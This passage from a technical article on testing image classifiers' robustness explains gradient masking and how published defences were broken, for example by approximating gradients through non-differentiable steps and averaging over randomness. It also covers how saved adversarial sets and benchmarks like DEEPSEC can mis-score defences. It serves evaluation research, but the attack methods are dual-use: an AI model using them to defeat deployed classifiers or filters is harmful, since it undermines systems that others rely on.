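| Inception v3, one-step-trained | 26.6% | 36.3% | 35.6% | 35.2% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, undefended | 50.7% | 38.0% | 38.0% | same network |
| Inception-ResNet v2, one-step-trained | 21.4% | 31.0% | 30.3% | 30.6% |

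The direct attack caused the most errors on the undefended networks, as expected. But on the one-step-trained networks, every set generated against an undefended network caused more errors than the direct attack. The trained Inception v3 misclassifies 22.0% of clean images, so the direct attack seemed to add fewer than five percentage points of error, while the saved images added 13 or 14. By the subtraction above, the direct attack missed adversarial examples for at least 9.7% of the images.

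Adversarial training can itself cause direct gradient attacks to fail. It lowers the loss on the examples an attack produces, and the attack computes those examples from the network's own gradients. Training can therefore lower the loss either by making the network robust or by changing its gradients so that the attack produces harmless examples. Tramèr and colleagues call the second outcome a degenerate minimum.

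The paper's measurements support this explanation. On undefended Inception v3, the one-step attack produced 19% of the loss that a longer attack did, compared with only 7% on the trained network. The trained network's loss curved sharply very close to each image, so the gradient there poorly predicted the loss further away. That gradient was larger on average than the undefended network's (0.17 against 0.10), so the loss was not flat around the images.

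Perturbations computed on the trained network were also less effective against other networks. Undefended Inception v4 misclassified 39.2% of adversarial images generated from undefended Inception v3, but 31.1% of those generated from the trained version. If the trained network had just learned to resist strong perturbations, its gradients should still have produced perturbations that fooled other networks.

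To get around the curved region, Tramèr and colleagues first moved every colour value up or down at random by half the budget, then used the other half for one gradient step. The trained Inception v3 misclassified 64.8% of images, up from 26.6%, with the same budget and number of gradient computations. An attack with two gradient steps and no random move reached only 58.3%, so a random first step worked better on this network than a first step along the gradient.

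The saved images had therefore revealed the fault but understated its size. The model's error rate was about 36% on those images and 65% under the direct attack after a simple repair.

The paper's remedy, ensemble adversarial training, adds adversarial images made against other networks to the training data. The network being trained can't weaken those images by changing its own gradients. One Inception v3 trained this way misclassified 43.3% of images under the direct one-step attack and at most 33.4% under any of 20 transferred attacks, so the direct attack was again the stronger. But longer attacks and the random-step attack still caused about as many errors as they had on the earlier network. A direct attack can therefore cause more errors than transferred attacks and still be too weak to test robustness.

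Liao and colleagues compared their denoiser with an adversarially trained Inception v3 that had similar training. That probably helps explain the Inception model's good scores on their saved images, which were also made with one-step and short iterative attacks on undefended networks.

### Obfuscated gradients

One-step training masks gradients by accident. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner describe defences whose design makes masking unavoidable, and call the result obfuscated gradients. They examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations that were claimed to be robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the two exceptions were the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and a variant of it. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

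Some of the seven contain a step with no usable derivative, like the rounding in the example. Suppose the defence puts such a step, g, in front of a classifier f, so that the whole system computes f(g(x)). A step that cleans an image usually leaves it almost unchanged, so g(x) ≈ x and the attacker can treat the derivative of g as 1:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

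In backward-pass approximation, the attacker runs the real g when computing the output and skips it when computing the gradient. In the rounding example, the approximate gradient at 0.62 is the undefended model's gradient at 0.6, which is 1, so PGD moves in the right direction. If g changes its input too much for this to work, the attacker finds a smooth function that approximates g and uses it only for the gradient. Attacks that also used the smooth function to compute the output were far weaker or useless. The approximate gradients are slightly wrong at each step, so the attack often needs more steps than usual.

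One of the seven defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the colour either leaves the row unchanged or flips a digit, so there is no gradient to follow. The designers wrote an attack for these rows and used it for adversarial training alongside the encoding. They reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, roughly 8/255.

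The designers' own results showed that their direct attack was failing. Adversarial examples transferred from an adversarially trained network without the encoding reduced accuracy to 67%, below the reported 80%. The new attack, which replaced each jump in the encoding with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient, reduced it to 30%, lower than the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding. Without adversarial training, thermometer encoding scored 50% under the designers' attack and 0% under the new one. As with one-step training, the transferred examples revealed only part of the hidden weakness, accounting for 13 of the 50 points between the reported accuracy and the final one.

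Other defences make random changes to the image or the network, so the gradient from one run may not help on the next. The attacker can instead work on the average output over the random changes t. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]$$

When a defence is randomised, the attacker runs it several times at every step and averages the gradients. Stochastic activation pruning, for example, randomly switches off units in the network, and its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. Averaging ten gradients at each of many steps reduced the defended network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%.

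A defence that randomly resizes and pads each image kept 32.8% accuracy in its designers' strongest test, an attack that averaged over a small fixed group of resizing patterns. The designers dismissed an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner ran such an attack by sampling new patterns as it went, and accuracy fell to 0%, even though they counted an image as fooled only if the system misclassified it all ten times they tested it.

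Defences that run a long loop on each image pose a third problem for gradient attacks, because the gradient can vanish or explode on its way back through the loop. PixelDefend uses an image-generating model to nudge each image towards a more probable one. Its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and considered an attack through the whole loop impractical. Approximating the backward pass avoids sending the gradient through the loop, and it reduced accuracy to 9%. Defense-GAN, the defence that the new attacks broke only partly, also rebuilds its inputs with a generative model. The attack on it succeeded on 45% of handwritten digits.

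### Checking the strength of an attack

The rounding example shows why no single check is enough. Doubling the number of steps, as Carlini and colleagues recommend, reveals an attack that stopped too early, but it wouldn't reveal the masked gradient, because PGD stays at 0.62 however many steps it runs.

Raising the attack budget would reveal the failure. With no limit, an attacker can replace the image with one from another class, so accuracy has to reach 0%. In the example, PGD would stay at 0.62 and the model would still be right. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to plot accuracy against the budget and extend the plot until accuracy reaches zero. On CIFAR-10, noise of size 0.2 on a 0–1 scale makes most images unrecognisable, so if a model seems to keep high accuracy there, the attack has probably failed to find adversarial examples that exist. Accuracy that rises with the budget is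 also a sign that the attack is failing.

A fixed set is a useful check on the direct attack at this stage. Carlini and colleagues suggest generating it from a source model as similar as possible to the defended one. If the defence adds parts to an existing classifier, the classifier without those parts is a good choice, because attacks on it reliably produce high-confidence adversarial examples. They also suggest using a strong adversarially trained model as the source, and attacking several source models at once.

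The results should be compared image by image, because the averages can look normal even when the direct attack is missing adversarial examples. Suppose the direct attack fools a model on 60 of 100 images and the saved set fools it on 30. If the direct attack failed on ten of those 30, it missed adversarial examples that exist, and those ten images are the place to look for the reason.

Attacks that use no gradients should almost always do worse than an attack with full access to the model, so gradient masking is likely if they do better. Even random guessing can help detect it. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying a few hundred thousand random perturbations on each of about a hundred images.

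Randomised defences can defeat gradient-free attacks too. The tester can fix the random choices, make sure the attack works on the resulting model, and then gradually bring the randomness back. If the attack fails even with the randomness fixed, the attack is probably faulty.

### Planting a known adversarial example

All these checks rely on signs that an attack has failed. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) propose a more direct test, which changes the model so that an adversarial example certainly exists and then checks whether the attack finds one. They call it the binarization test because the changed model has only two classes.

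For each clean image, the tester draws random perturbed versions, some well inside the budget and at least one exactly at its limit. The tester runs all the images through the defended network up to its last layer, then trains a new last layer to put the clean image and the inner versions in class 0 and the versions at the limit in class 1. If the new layer separates them perfectly, each version at the limit is an adversarial example for the clean image. If it can't, the tester skips that image. The earlier layers don't change, so anything in them that masks gradients still does.

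The tester now runs the original attack on the changed network. The test score is the share of images for which the attack finds an adversarial example, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. For comparison, they also try about as many random perturbations as the attack makes queries. If random perturbations do nearly as well as the attack, passing is only weak evidence that the attack is strong.

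They applied the test to thirteen published defences, and the original attacks failed it on eleven of them. Two of those eleven defences had not yet been broken. One of these two was a CIFAR-10 defence with a reported accuracy of 60.15%. In the test, its designers' attack found an adversarial example for only 4% of images, although every image had one.

The cause was a programming mistake. Some layers of the network kept updating their statistics during the attack, which changed the model. Zimmermann and colleagues froze those layers and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The repaired attack scored 1.0 on the test and reduced the defence's accuracy to 1% or less.

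The other unbroken defence was a detector, and detectors need two versions of the test. In one, the planted example must get past the detector. In the other, the tester reverses the detector's decision, so the attack must find an input that the detector would normally reject. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version by luck but is unlikely to pass both. The designers' attack scored 0.26 and 0.63. An attack on the classifier and detector together scored 0.99 and reduced the reported accuracy of 99% to below 12%.

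Two faulty evaluations passed the test. In one, the changed network was so easy to fool that random guessing succeeded more than three quarters of the time. In the other, the attack pushed each image away from the label the model predicted rather than away from the correct label, so it corrected the model's mistake on some images. The test can't detect that error because the changed network always classifies the clean image correctly, so the two labels are the same. The standard form of the test also requires a network with an ordinary linear last layer.

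A fixed set would probably do badly on the binarization test, because each image tries only one perturbation, computed on a different model, and the planted example could be anywhere at the limit of the perturbation budget. The test is therefore better suited to attacks that can search the model under test. The fixed set is still a quick way to show that such a search has failed.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

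Many faulty evaluations come from poor attack settings, so Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to need no tuning. It combines four attacks that fail for different reasons:

- Auto-PGD with the usual training loss takes 100 steps. It starts with a large step size and halves it when progress stalls, then continues from the best point so far.
- Auto-PGD with a second loss function aims at each of the nine most likely wrong classes in turn.
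- FAB also aims at nine wrong classes, but looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches each one.
- Square Attack makes up to 5,000 queries, uses random search and needs no gradients.

The second loss is there because high confidence can mask gradients. The usual loss depends on p_y, the probability the model gives to the correct class. If p_y is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the gradient becomes exactly zero. A model can reach this state without any change to its decisions, for example by multiplying all its class scores by 1,000. Croce and Hein use a ratio that such scaling doesn't affect:

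$$\frac{\max_{i \neq y} z_i \;-\; z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here z_y is the correct class's score, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. The ratio is positive only if some wrong class scores higher than the correct one. The targeted attack, which aims at chosen classes, uses a slightly different version of the ratio. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, accuracy was 89.5% under Auto-PGD with the usual loss and 0% with the targeted ratio.

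Square Attack uses no gradients, so it can succeed where gradients are misleading. Another CIFAR-10 classifier had 79.3% accuracy on clean images. The two versions of Auto-PGD reduced its accuracy to 40.0% and 32.3%, while FAB found no adversarial examples. Square Attack reduced it to 20.4%, and the four attacks together reduced it to 18.5%. The classifier's designers had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. A gradient-free attack that beats three gradient-based ones is strong evidence of gradient masking, and AutoAttack makes this comparison automatically because it runs all four.

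RobustBench uses AutoAttack as the standard test for its leaderboard of more than 120 models. Its maintainers describe AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary, since adaptive attacks are slow to develop and by definition can't be standardized.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy under AutoAttack for 30 classifiers, most of them from RobustBench, using 1,000 images per test. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best two of 20 classifiers both scored 67.8%. On ImageNet at 4/255, the best of ten scored 53.9%. The paper covers only a selection of classifiers, so the top entries on RobustBench's leaderboard may score higher. Even so, 67.8% is well above the 44.0% that Mądry and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 classifier scored under AutoAttack.

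### Where AutoAttack falls short

A defence can have usable gradients and still mislead AutoAttack. Standard attacks on the dummy-class defence described earlier often push an image of class y into that class's partner, y + K, which the system converts back to the correct label. The attack that Yu and colleagues designed uses a weighted sum of two losses:

$$\alpha\, L(z, y) + (1-\alpha)\, L(z, y+K), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-c\,(z_y - z_{y+K})}}$$

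L is the usual loss, applied after dividing all the scores z by the gap between the highest two, which keeps the gradient from vanishing when the model is overconfident. K is the number of real classes, and c controls how sharply the weight α shifts towards the higher of the two outputs. Putting all the weight on the higher output would make the attack jump back and forth between its two goals, and gradual weighting worked better in the paper's tests.

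On CIFAR-10, this attack reduced accuracy more in three steps than AutoAttack did with its full budget of about 4,900. When the dummy classes were combined with another training method, accuracy was 50.2% under AutoAttack and 39.8% under a version of the new attack that also targets specific wrong classes. That gap of 10.4 points is much smaller than the first defence's 29. On CIFAR-100, the first defence's accuracy fell from 25.2% to 10.6%.

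Running AutoAttack for more steps is unlikely to reveal this problem, because the attack is already optimizing the wrong objective effectively. A very large perturbation budget might reveal it, because accuracy should then fall to zero, but images that end up in the partner class would keep it higher.

AutoAttack also tests only one budget at a time and doesn't show how much a better attack might find. Scionis and colleagues address this with minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest perturbation that fools the model on each image. One run then gives accuracy at every budget, because an image counts as correct at budget ε if the smallest perturbation found for it is larger than ε.

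No single attack finds the smallest perturbation for every image, so the researchers built ensembles of attacks. They ran a pool of attacks on 17 robust classifiers and recorded the smallest perturbation found for each image. An algorithm then built up the ensemble in steps, each time giving more queries to the attack that moved it furthest toward those best results per added query. They stopped at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image and tested the three resulting ensembles on 13 other classifiers.

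In most cases, the largest ensemble came closer than AutoAttack to the best known results across the whole range of budgets. At the single budgets that AutoAttack normally uses, the outcome depended on the distance measure. For ℓ2, the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 classifiers. The largest gap was on an ImageNet classifier, where AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 20.3% and the ensemble reduced it to 15.5%. For ℓ∞, the most common measure, the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on only five of the 13, and AutoAttack was ahead by 0.2 points on average.

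The smaller ensembles can save time because further queries can only lower a model's accuracy. If a new defence is already less accurate after 4,000 queries than an established one is after 12,000, the tester can reject it without running the remaining queries. This comparison covers only measured accuracy, and a better attack could lower the established defence's score too.

The ensembles are a worse test of models with masked gradients because every attack in the pool follows gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that defences with obfuscated gradients or steps without derivatives are "not faithfully evaluated". On the classifier that FAB couldn't fool at all, Square Attack lowered accuracy about 12 points further than the best gradient-based attack did. A tester who uses a purely gradient-based ensemble needs to add a gradient-free attack or a set of adversarial examples saved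 from another model.

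## How the choice of inputs, budget and averaging changes the score

A tester who saves a set of adversarial images has to decide which ones to keep, how much the attacker may change each image, and how to combine the results into a score. These decisions can raise or lower the score even when the models stay the same. The best-documented case is *DEEPSEC*, a testing platform presented by Ling, Ji and colleagues (2019).

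DEEPSEC brings together 16 attacks and 13 defences. Half of the attacks try to cause any error and half aim at a particular wrong label. The project page, *A Uniform Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, gives the purpose of the security tests as letting users determine whether the models they plan to deploy resist current attacks. Ling and colleagues ran the tests in four steps:

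1. They trained undefended classifiers for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10, and chose clean images at random.
2. They ran every attack on the undefended classifiers and saved the results.
3. They applied each defence to the original classifier and saved the defended models.
4. They ran the defended models on the saved adversarial images.

The DEEPSEC paper concluded that all the defences were "more or less" effective. *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* (Carlini, 2019) called this false because most of the defences had no robustness against the best attacks known at the time.

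Carlini had also raised his main objection on the project's GitHub page, under the title *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner*. Ling and colleagues replied that their paper stated at the start that it considered "non-adaptive and white-box" attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the target model but is unaware of any defence. They also argued that an adaptive attack's result depends heavily on the attacker's skill, and that nobody can prove a given adaptive attack is the best one. Users could attack most of the defended models directly by loading a different model file.

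The result of an adaptive attack depends on the attacker's skill, since Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences that had mostly survived their designers' own adaptive attacks. But even a weaker attack is useful, because any attack on the defended model gives an upper bound on its robust accuracy. Carlini also accepts that a white-box test may use unmodified attacks, as long as they have direct access to the defended model. If loading a different file was enough to provide that access, Ling and colleagues could have run such a test on most of their defences.

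In his answer on GitHub, Carlini asked them to describe their results as "transfer-only" wherever they drew general conclusions. A speaker at another security conference had already quoted the paper as evidence that existing defences work in the white-box setting.

### Keeping only the images that fooled the source

DEEPSEC tested the defended models only on the images that had fooled the undefended one. This makes the scores for different attacks impossible to compare, as Carlini shows with two attacks on CIFAR-10. The first, LLC, takes one gradient step towards the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability. The second, ILLC, takes many smaller steps towards it. Starting from 1,000 clean images, LLC fooled the undefended classifier on 134 and ILLC on all 1,000, so the defended models were tested on a different set of images for each attack.

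Ling and colleagues then ran an adversarially trained classifier on the images that had succeeded against the undefended model. LLC succeeded again on 39% of its 134 images (about 52), and ILLC on 16.3% of its 1,000 (163). LLC's success rate was more than twice ILLC's, but ILLC succeeded on about three times as many images. Carlini points out in an earlier draft of the critique that DEEPSEC doesn't report what happened on LLC's other 866 images.

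The missing images could reverse the order of the two attacks. Let q be the share of images that fooled the source, F_kept the target's accuracy on those images, and F_rest its accuracy on the others. Its accuracy on the whole set is then

$$F = q\,F_{\text{kept}} + (1-q)\,F_{\text{rest}}$$

For LLC, 134 of the 1,000 images were kept (q = 0.134), and the target classified 61.2% of them correctly (F_kept = 0.612). If it also classified 90% of the missing images correctly, its accuracy on all 1,000 would be 86.1%, compared with 83.7% for ILLC, so LLC would be the weaker attack. The two attacks would tie if the target misclassified 111 of the 866 images missing for LLC.

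Carlini considers ILLC much stronger, citing the paper that introduced it. It may not be stronger on transferred examples, though, because Kurakin and others found that attacks with many steps can be stronger against the source model and still transfer worse. DEEPSEC's figures are consistent with ILLC being either stronger or weaker here.

Keeping only the images on which the attack fooled the source usually makes the target look less robust than it is. An image that a weak attack pushes across the source's decision boundary was probably close to it, and images that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. Suppose a target has a robust accuracy of 60% on 100 images, and a weak attack fools the source on 20 of them. If 12 of these 20 also fool the target, its accuracy on the selected images is 40%. This score is below 60%, so it is not an upper bound on the target's robust accuracy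 on all 100 images. It is still an upper bound for the 20 selected images, but they are not typical of the 100.

A small selected set also gives a noisier score. The standard error is about 4.2 points for LLC's 39% on 134 images and 1.2 points for ILLC's 16.3% on 1,000.

The opposite mistake is to keep all the images but save the clean version wherever the attack failed. AutoAttack does this by default, and Croce, Gowal and colleagues traced some inflated scores to it. A tester can avoid both errors by saving the perturbed version of every image, including those that didn't fool the source model, and reporting how many did.

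Comparisons of attack success rates have similar problems outside image classification. In *Comparison Requires Valid Measurement*, Chouldechova and colleagues examine tests of language models and conclude that many published comparisons use rates that measure different things.

### Budgets that erase the class

An error shows a weakness only if the original label still fits the image after the attack. DEEPSEC's main tests on CIFAR-10 used ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 on a 0–1 scale, which let the attacker change each colour value by up to about 25 or 51 out of 255. Carlini notes that these are roughly three and six times the usual budget. In his draft, he adds that people often have trouble classifying CIFAR-10 images with noise of size 0.1. A model that misclassifies such images may still be robust to changes that leave the object recognisable.

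DEEPSEC also used budgets as high as 0.5 and 0.6. At 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same grey square. A model without random steps always gives that square the same label. If the test images are divided equally among ten classes, that label is right for one image in ten, so no model can have a robust accuracy above 10%.

A larger budget lets the attacker draw a new picture. At 0.6, a black pixel can take any value from 0 to 0.6 and a white one any value from 0.4 to 1. All pixels can therefore reach the range from 0.4 to 0.6, whatever they were at the start:

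$$1-\varepsilon \;\le\; x'_j \;\le\; \varepsilon \qquad \text{for } \varepsilon \ge 0.5$$

Here x′ⱼ is the new value of pixel j. The attacker can use this range to replace a photograph of a cat with a faint, low-contrast photograph of a dog. The test then counts "dog" as an error, even though it is a reasonable answer.

Very large budgets are still useful for checking whether an attack works, as Carlini and colleagues recommend, but the resulting score shouldn't be presented as a measure of robustness. If a model scores 40% at a budget of 0.5, the attack has missed adversarial examples for at least 30% of the images.

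DEEPSEC reports that an attacker is less likely to succeed on handwritten digits with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2, which is a clear sign of a failing attack. In the draft, Carlini attributes a similar anomaly to FGSM, which takes one step of a fixed length and can't stop early. A tester who has saved sets at several budgets can correct for this by counting the attack on an image as successful at budget ε if any saved version that changes the image by at most ε fools the target.

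A budget can also go beyond what a particular defence was designed to resist, even if the changes leave the image's class recognisable. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues is meant to resist ℓ∞ changes below 0.031 on CIFAR-10, but DEEPSEC also tested it against attacks that limit the number of pixels changed or the sum of all the changes. Such tests can be useful because a real attacker may not keep to the defence's chosen limit. But a low score on them doesn't contradict the designers' claim, and Carlini asks testers to say explicitly when they go beyond it. Tramèr and colleagues tested thirteen defences, each under the limits for which its designers had claimed robustness.

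Some attacks have no budget and look for the smallest change that causes an error. With enough distortion they should always succeed, even if they have to turn one object into another. For these attacks, Carlini recommends reporting the size of the change needed rather than the success rate.

### Averages over attacks and distance measures

DEEPSEC summarised each defence by its average accuracy over the attacks. Google Brain's 2017 competition scored defences the same way. The winner averaged 95.3% but had only 11.8% accuracy under the most damaging attack. Adding more attacks that don't work would raise such an average without making the model more robust.

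An average can also put defences in the wrong order. In DEEPSEC, a defence called NAT, a simpler form of adversarial training, had the highest average on CIFAR-10. According to Carlini, direct attacks had already shown NAT to be less accurate than the method of Mądry and colleagues under every distance measure. Faulty code may also have contributed to the wrong order, because DEEPSEC's version of the Mądry method differed from the original in ways that probably weakened it.

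The average also combined attacks with different distance measures. Carlini explains that a reported robustness of 60% would mean that an attacker fails 60% of the time if they pick a distance measure at random (ℓ∞ 50% of the time, ℓ2 45% and ℓ0 5%) and then pick a random attack of that type. No real attacker would choose attacks this way. The weights depend only on how many attacks of each type were in the collection, so adding another ℓ2 attack would change a defence's score.

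Selection makes this average even harder to interpret. LLC's score came from 134 images and ILLC's from 1,000, but the average weights the two scores equally, so each LLC image has more than seven times as much influence as each ILLC image.

Averaging over budgets hides how accuracy changes with the budget. If a model scores 80% at 2/255, 65% at 4/255 and 35% at 8/255, the average is 60%, which overstates its accuracy at the largest budget and understates it at the smallest. A plot of accuracy against budget, with one curve for each distance measure, shows the change. At each budget, the tester can combine the attacks image by image.

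DEEPSEC's tests of detectors have a related fault. A detector rejects an input when its suspicion score passes a threshold, and a stricter threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more clean images. Ling and colleagues adjusted the settings separately for each attack, aiming for similar false-alarm rates. In his draft, Carlini objects that a defender has to choose the threshold before knowing which attack will come. The false-alarm rates still ranged from 1.5% to 9.0%, so the detection rates were not comparable. The simplest correction is to set one threshold on clean images and use it for every attack.

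### Faulty attacks and single runs

A saved test set retains the effects of any mistake in the code that generated it. On handwritten digits at ε = 0.3, DEEPSEC reports that FGSM fooled the undefended classifier 30.4% of the time, while Carlini's implementation fooled the same classifier 66% of the time. To check an earlier version of this comparison, Carlini loaded the classifier into an established attack library, generated and saved adversarial images, and ran the original classifier on them. The loaded copy and the original had the same error rate, so the difference came from DEEPSEC's attack and not from an error in copying the model.

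Like FGSM, DEEPSEC's iterative attacks were weak. At the same budget, they succeeded 75.6% and 82.4% of the time, while Carlini cites earlier work in which the same attacks reached 100%. A weak attack on the source model produces weak perturbations for every model tested later, so it tends to make all the defences look better. Comparing the attack's success rate on the source model with published results is an easy way to catch this before saving the set.

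Similar bugs have continued to appear in published work. Carlini's *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* describes a defence, published at the same conference five years later, whose test code contained an error. Changing one line reduced the defended model's accuracy to 0%.

Mistakes in reproducing a defence, by contrast, make it look weaker than it is. Carlini found that DEEPSEC's version of Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training differed from the original in three ways. It trained on clean images as well as adversarial ones, used a smaller network, and stopped after 20 passes through the training data, although the method needs 83 to converge. A low score for this model is therefore weak evidence about the published defence.

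The faulty FGSM code's success rate also varied between runs. Carlini ran it 16 times and got an average success rate of 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Two single runs would have to differ by about 19 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the 95% level. DEEPSEC reported no error bars, and Carlini concluded that many of its comparisons between attacks would not be significant.

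The cause of the variation is unclear. FGSM has no random step, and drawing a new sample of 1,000 images each time would produce a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points. Something else in the code probably changed between runs.

Saving the images hides this kind of variation, because the set comes from a single run and gives a model the same score every time. If that run happened to be weak, every model's score is too high. Making several sets in separate runs shows how large the variation is, and the tester can then combine them image by image for a tighter bound.

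### The source model's disadvantage

The perturbations were made to defeat one particular model, so that model usually does worse on the saved images than it would on images made for another. Every other model is tested with a transfer attack rather than a direct one, which makes it look more robust by comparison, whether or not it has a defence. Liao and colleagues' undefended ResNet scored 47 points higher than Inception v3 for this reason.

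The same bias arises without any perturbations. Suppose two models each misclassify 200 of 1,000 photographs and share 100 of these mistakes. If a tester builds a hard test from the first model's mistakes, the first model scores 0% on it and the second scores 50%, even though they are equally accurate on the original photographs. Using the second model's mistakes instead reverses the scores.

*Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a well-known test of this kind. Its makers collected photographs from websites such as iNaturalist and Flickr and ran them through ResNet-50 classifiers. They deleted every photograph that the classifiers labelled correctly, and any for which a classifier gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. This left 8,925 (11%) of the 81,413 dragonfly photographs. People then removed photographs that contained several objects. The final set has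 7,500 unmodified photographs in 200 classes, according to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021).

The ResNet-50 classifiers used to filter ImageNet-A score zero on it by construction. The filtering removed 89% of the dragonfly photographs as too easy, so that score doesn't mean the classifiers usually fail on dragonflies. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) reports that the remaining photographs also fool models whose parameters played no part in the filtering. ImageNet-A therefore captures difficulties that many models share, but it can't show how much better a new network is than the one used to select the images.

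*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured this disadvantage with 18 language models. The study started from four English-language question sets. In MNLI and SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The other two are multiple-choice tests of common sense.

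To filter a collection, they first trained a model briefly on the task and used it to turn each question into a list of numbers. They then trained many simple classifiers on these numbers, each on a random part of the training questions, and removed the test questions that most of the classifiers answered correctly. They repeated this until few questions were being removed, then tested fully trained versions of all 18 models on the remaining questions. These versions were trained separately from the models used for filtering, although each pair shared the same pretrained starting point.

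Filtering made the tests harder for nearly every model. Most scored between 80% and 90% on the original MNLI questions, but none scored above 45% on the questions left after filtering with the strongest model. Guessing would give about 33%. Filtering hurt the score of the model used for it more than the scores of the others. None of the 18 models rose in the ranking on questions filtered with its own pretrained version, and all except the weakest models, which had little room to fall, dropped several places.

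A defended model often keeps some or all of the parameters of the undefended model used to generate the test set. It may then share that model's disadvantage on the set, while a defence built on a different network is less affected. Comparing the accuracy of defences on the set therefore partly measures how different each one is from the undefended model.

The rest of the ranking also depended on which model did the filtering. Phang and colleagues suggest that this may be partly noise. On MNLI and SNLI, all the models scored between about 35% and 45% with the strongest filters, so a few extra correct answers could move a model several places.

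The filtered questions also had more disputed labels, especially when the filter was stronger. Five people had labelled each MNLI and SNLI question, and at least three had to agree for it to be included. Some of the disputed questions may be hard but valid, while others may be ambiguous or mislabelled. Using several models as filters might spread the disadvantage more evenly, but Phang and colleagues don't expect it to solve the labelling problem, which appeared with every filter they tried.

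Phang and colleagues found similar signs in ANLI, for which people wrote questions intended to fool a particular model. In the second and third rounds, the target was RoBERTa-Large. Most other models scored about as well on these questions as they would have by guessing, but RoBERTa-Large scored markedly worse. Phang and colleagues treat this result as tentative because the sample of target models was small. They recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the target model's own score to judge how hard a test set is.

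The size of the disadvantage varies between source models. *Almost for Free* (2026) tests an attack that perturbs images with simple filters, such as blurring, tuned to fool one network. The table gives each filter's success rate on the other two networks, as a percentage of its success rate on the network it was tuned for.

| Filter tuned on | Tested on | Stronger perturbation | Weaker perturbation |
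|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | ResNet | 102% | 98% |
| VGG | Inception | 96% | 102% |
| ResNet | VGG | 93% | 50% |
| ResNet | Inception | 82% | 51% |
| Inception | VGG | 86% | 91% |
| Inception | ResNet | 69% | 75% |

Filters tuned on VGG worked almost equally well on VGG, ResNet and Inception, so a test set made with them would show almost no difference in robustness between the networks. With the weaker perturbation, filters tuned on ResNet were only about half as successful on VGG and Inception as on ResNet, so a test set made with them would make VGG and Inception look much more robust than ResNet. This bias was smaller with the stronger perturbation.

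A tester can measure the bias by including an undefended network that differs from the source. If that network's accuracy exceeds the source's by nearly as much as the defended model's does, the defence has added little. Making a test set from each model and running it on the others gives a fairer ranking of how well models resist transfer attacks. Only attacking each model directly tests them all on examples made against them, as the source was.

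### Corrections for each choice

In this table, a score is "too high" or "too low" relative to the model's robust accuracy on all the original inputs, at a budget that preserves the correct label.

| Choice | Likely error in the score | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping only images that fooled the source | Too low, and not comparable between attacks | Keep every image and report how many fooled the source |
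| Saving the clean image where the attack failed | Too high | Save the perturbed image even if it failed |
| Using a budget that can erase the class | Too low | Use a smaller budget, and keep very large ones for checking the attack |
| Testing a defence beyond its claimed limits | Too low as a test of the claim | Test the claim first and label other results separately |
| Averaging over attacks | Too high | Count an image as correct only if every attack fails on it |
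| Averaging over budgets or distance measures | Too high for the hardest case, too low for the easiest | Plot accuracy against budget, with one curve per measure |
| Tuning a detector separately for each attack | Too high | Fix one threshold on clean images |
| Using a faulty attack | Too high | Check its success on the source against an established implementation |
| Using a faulty copy of a defence | Usually too low | Use the designers' code or trained model |
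| Relying on one run | Too high if the run was weak | Make several sets, report the variation and combine them image by image |
| Comparing the source with other models | Too high for the others relative to the source | Include a different undefended network and attack each model directly |
| Filtering natural inputs by one model's mistakes | Too low, especially for that model and its relatives | Filter with several models, check the labels and leave the filtering models out of the ranking |

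## What the score says about attackers who cannot see the model

Robust accuracy accounts for every change within the budget, including changes that nobody is likely to find without the model's weights. Many companies keep those weights secret and limit how often a user can query the model. For these models, accuracy on images made with another model may better predict what attackers will achieve. Liao and colleagues gave a similar reason for paying less attention to direct attacks on their denoiser.

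### Evidence from real attacks

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for gradient-based attacks outside research papers. They found no incidents involving adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. They then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the others, the researchers found tricks that phishers have used for decades.

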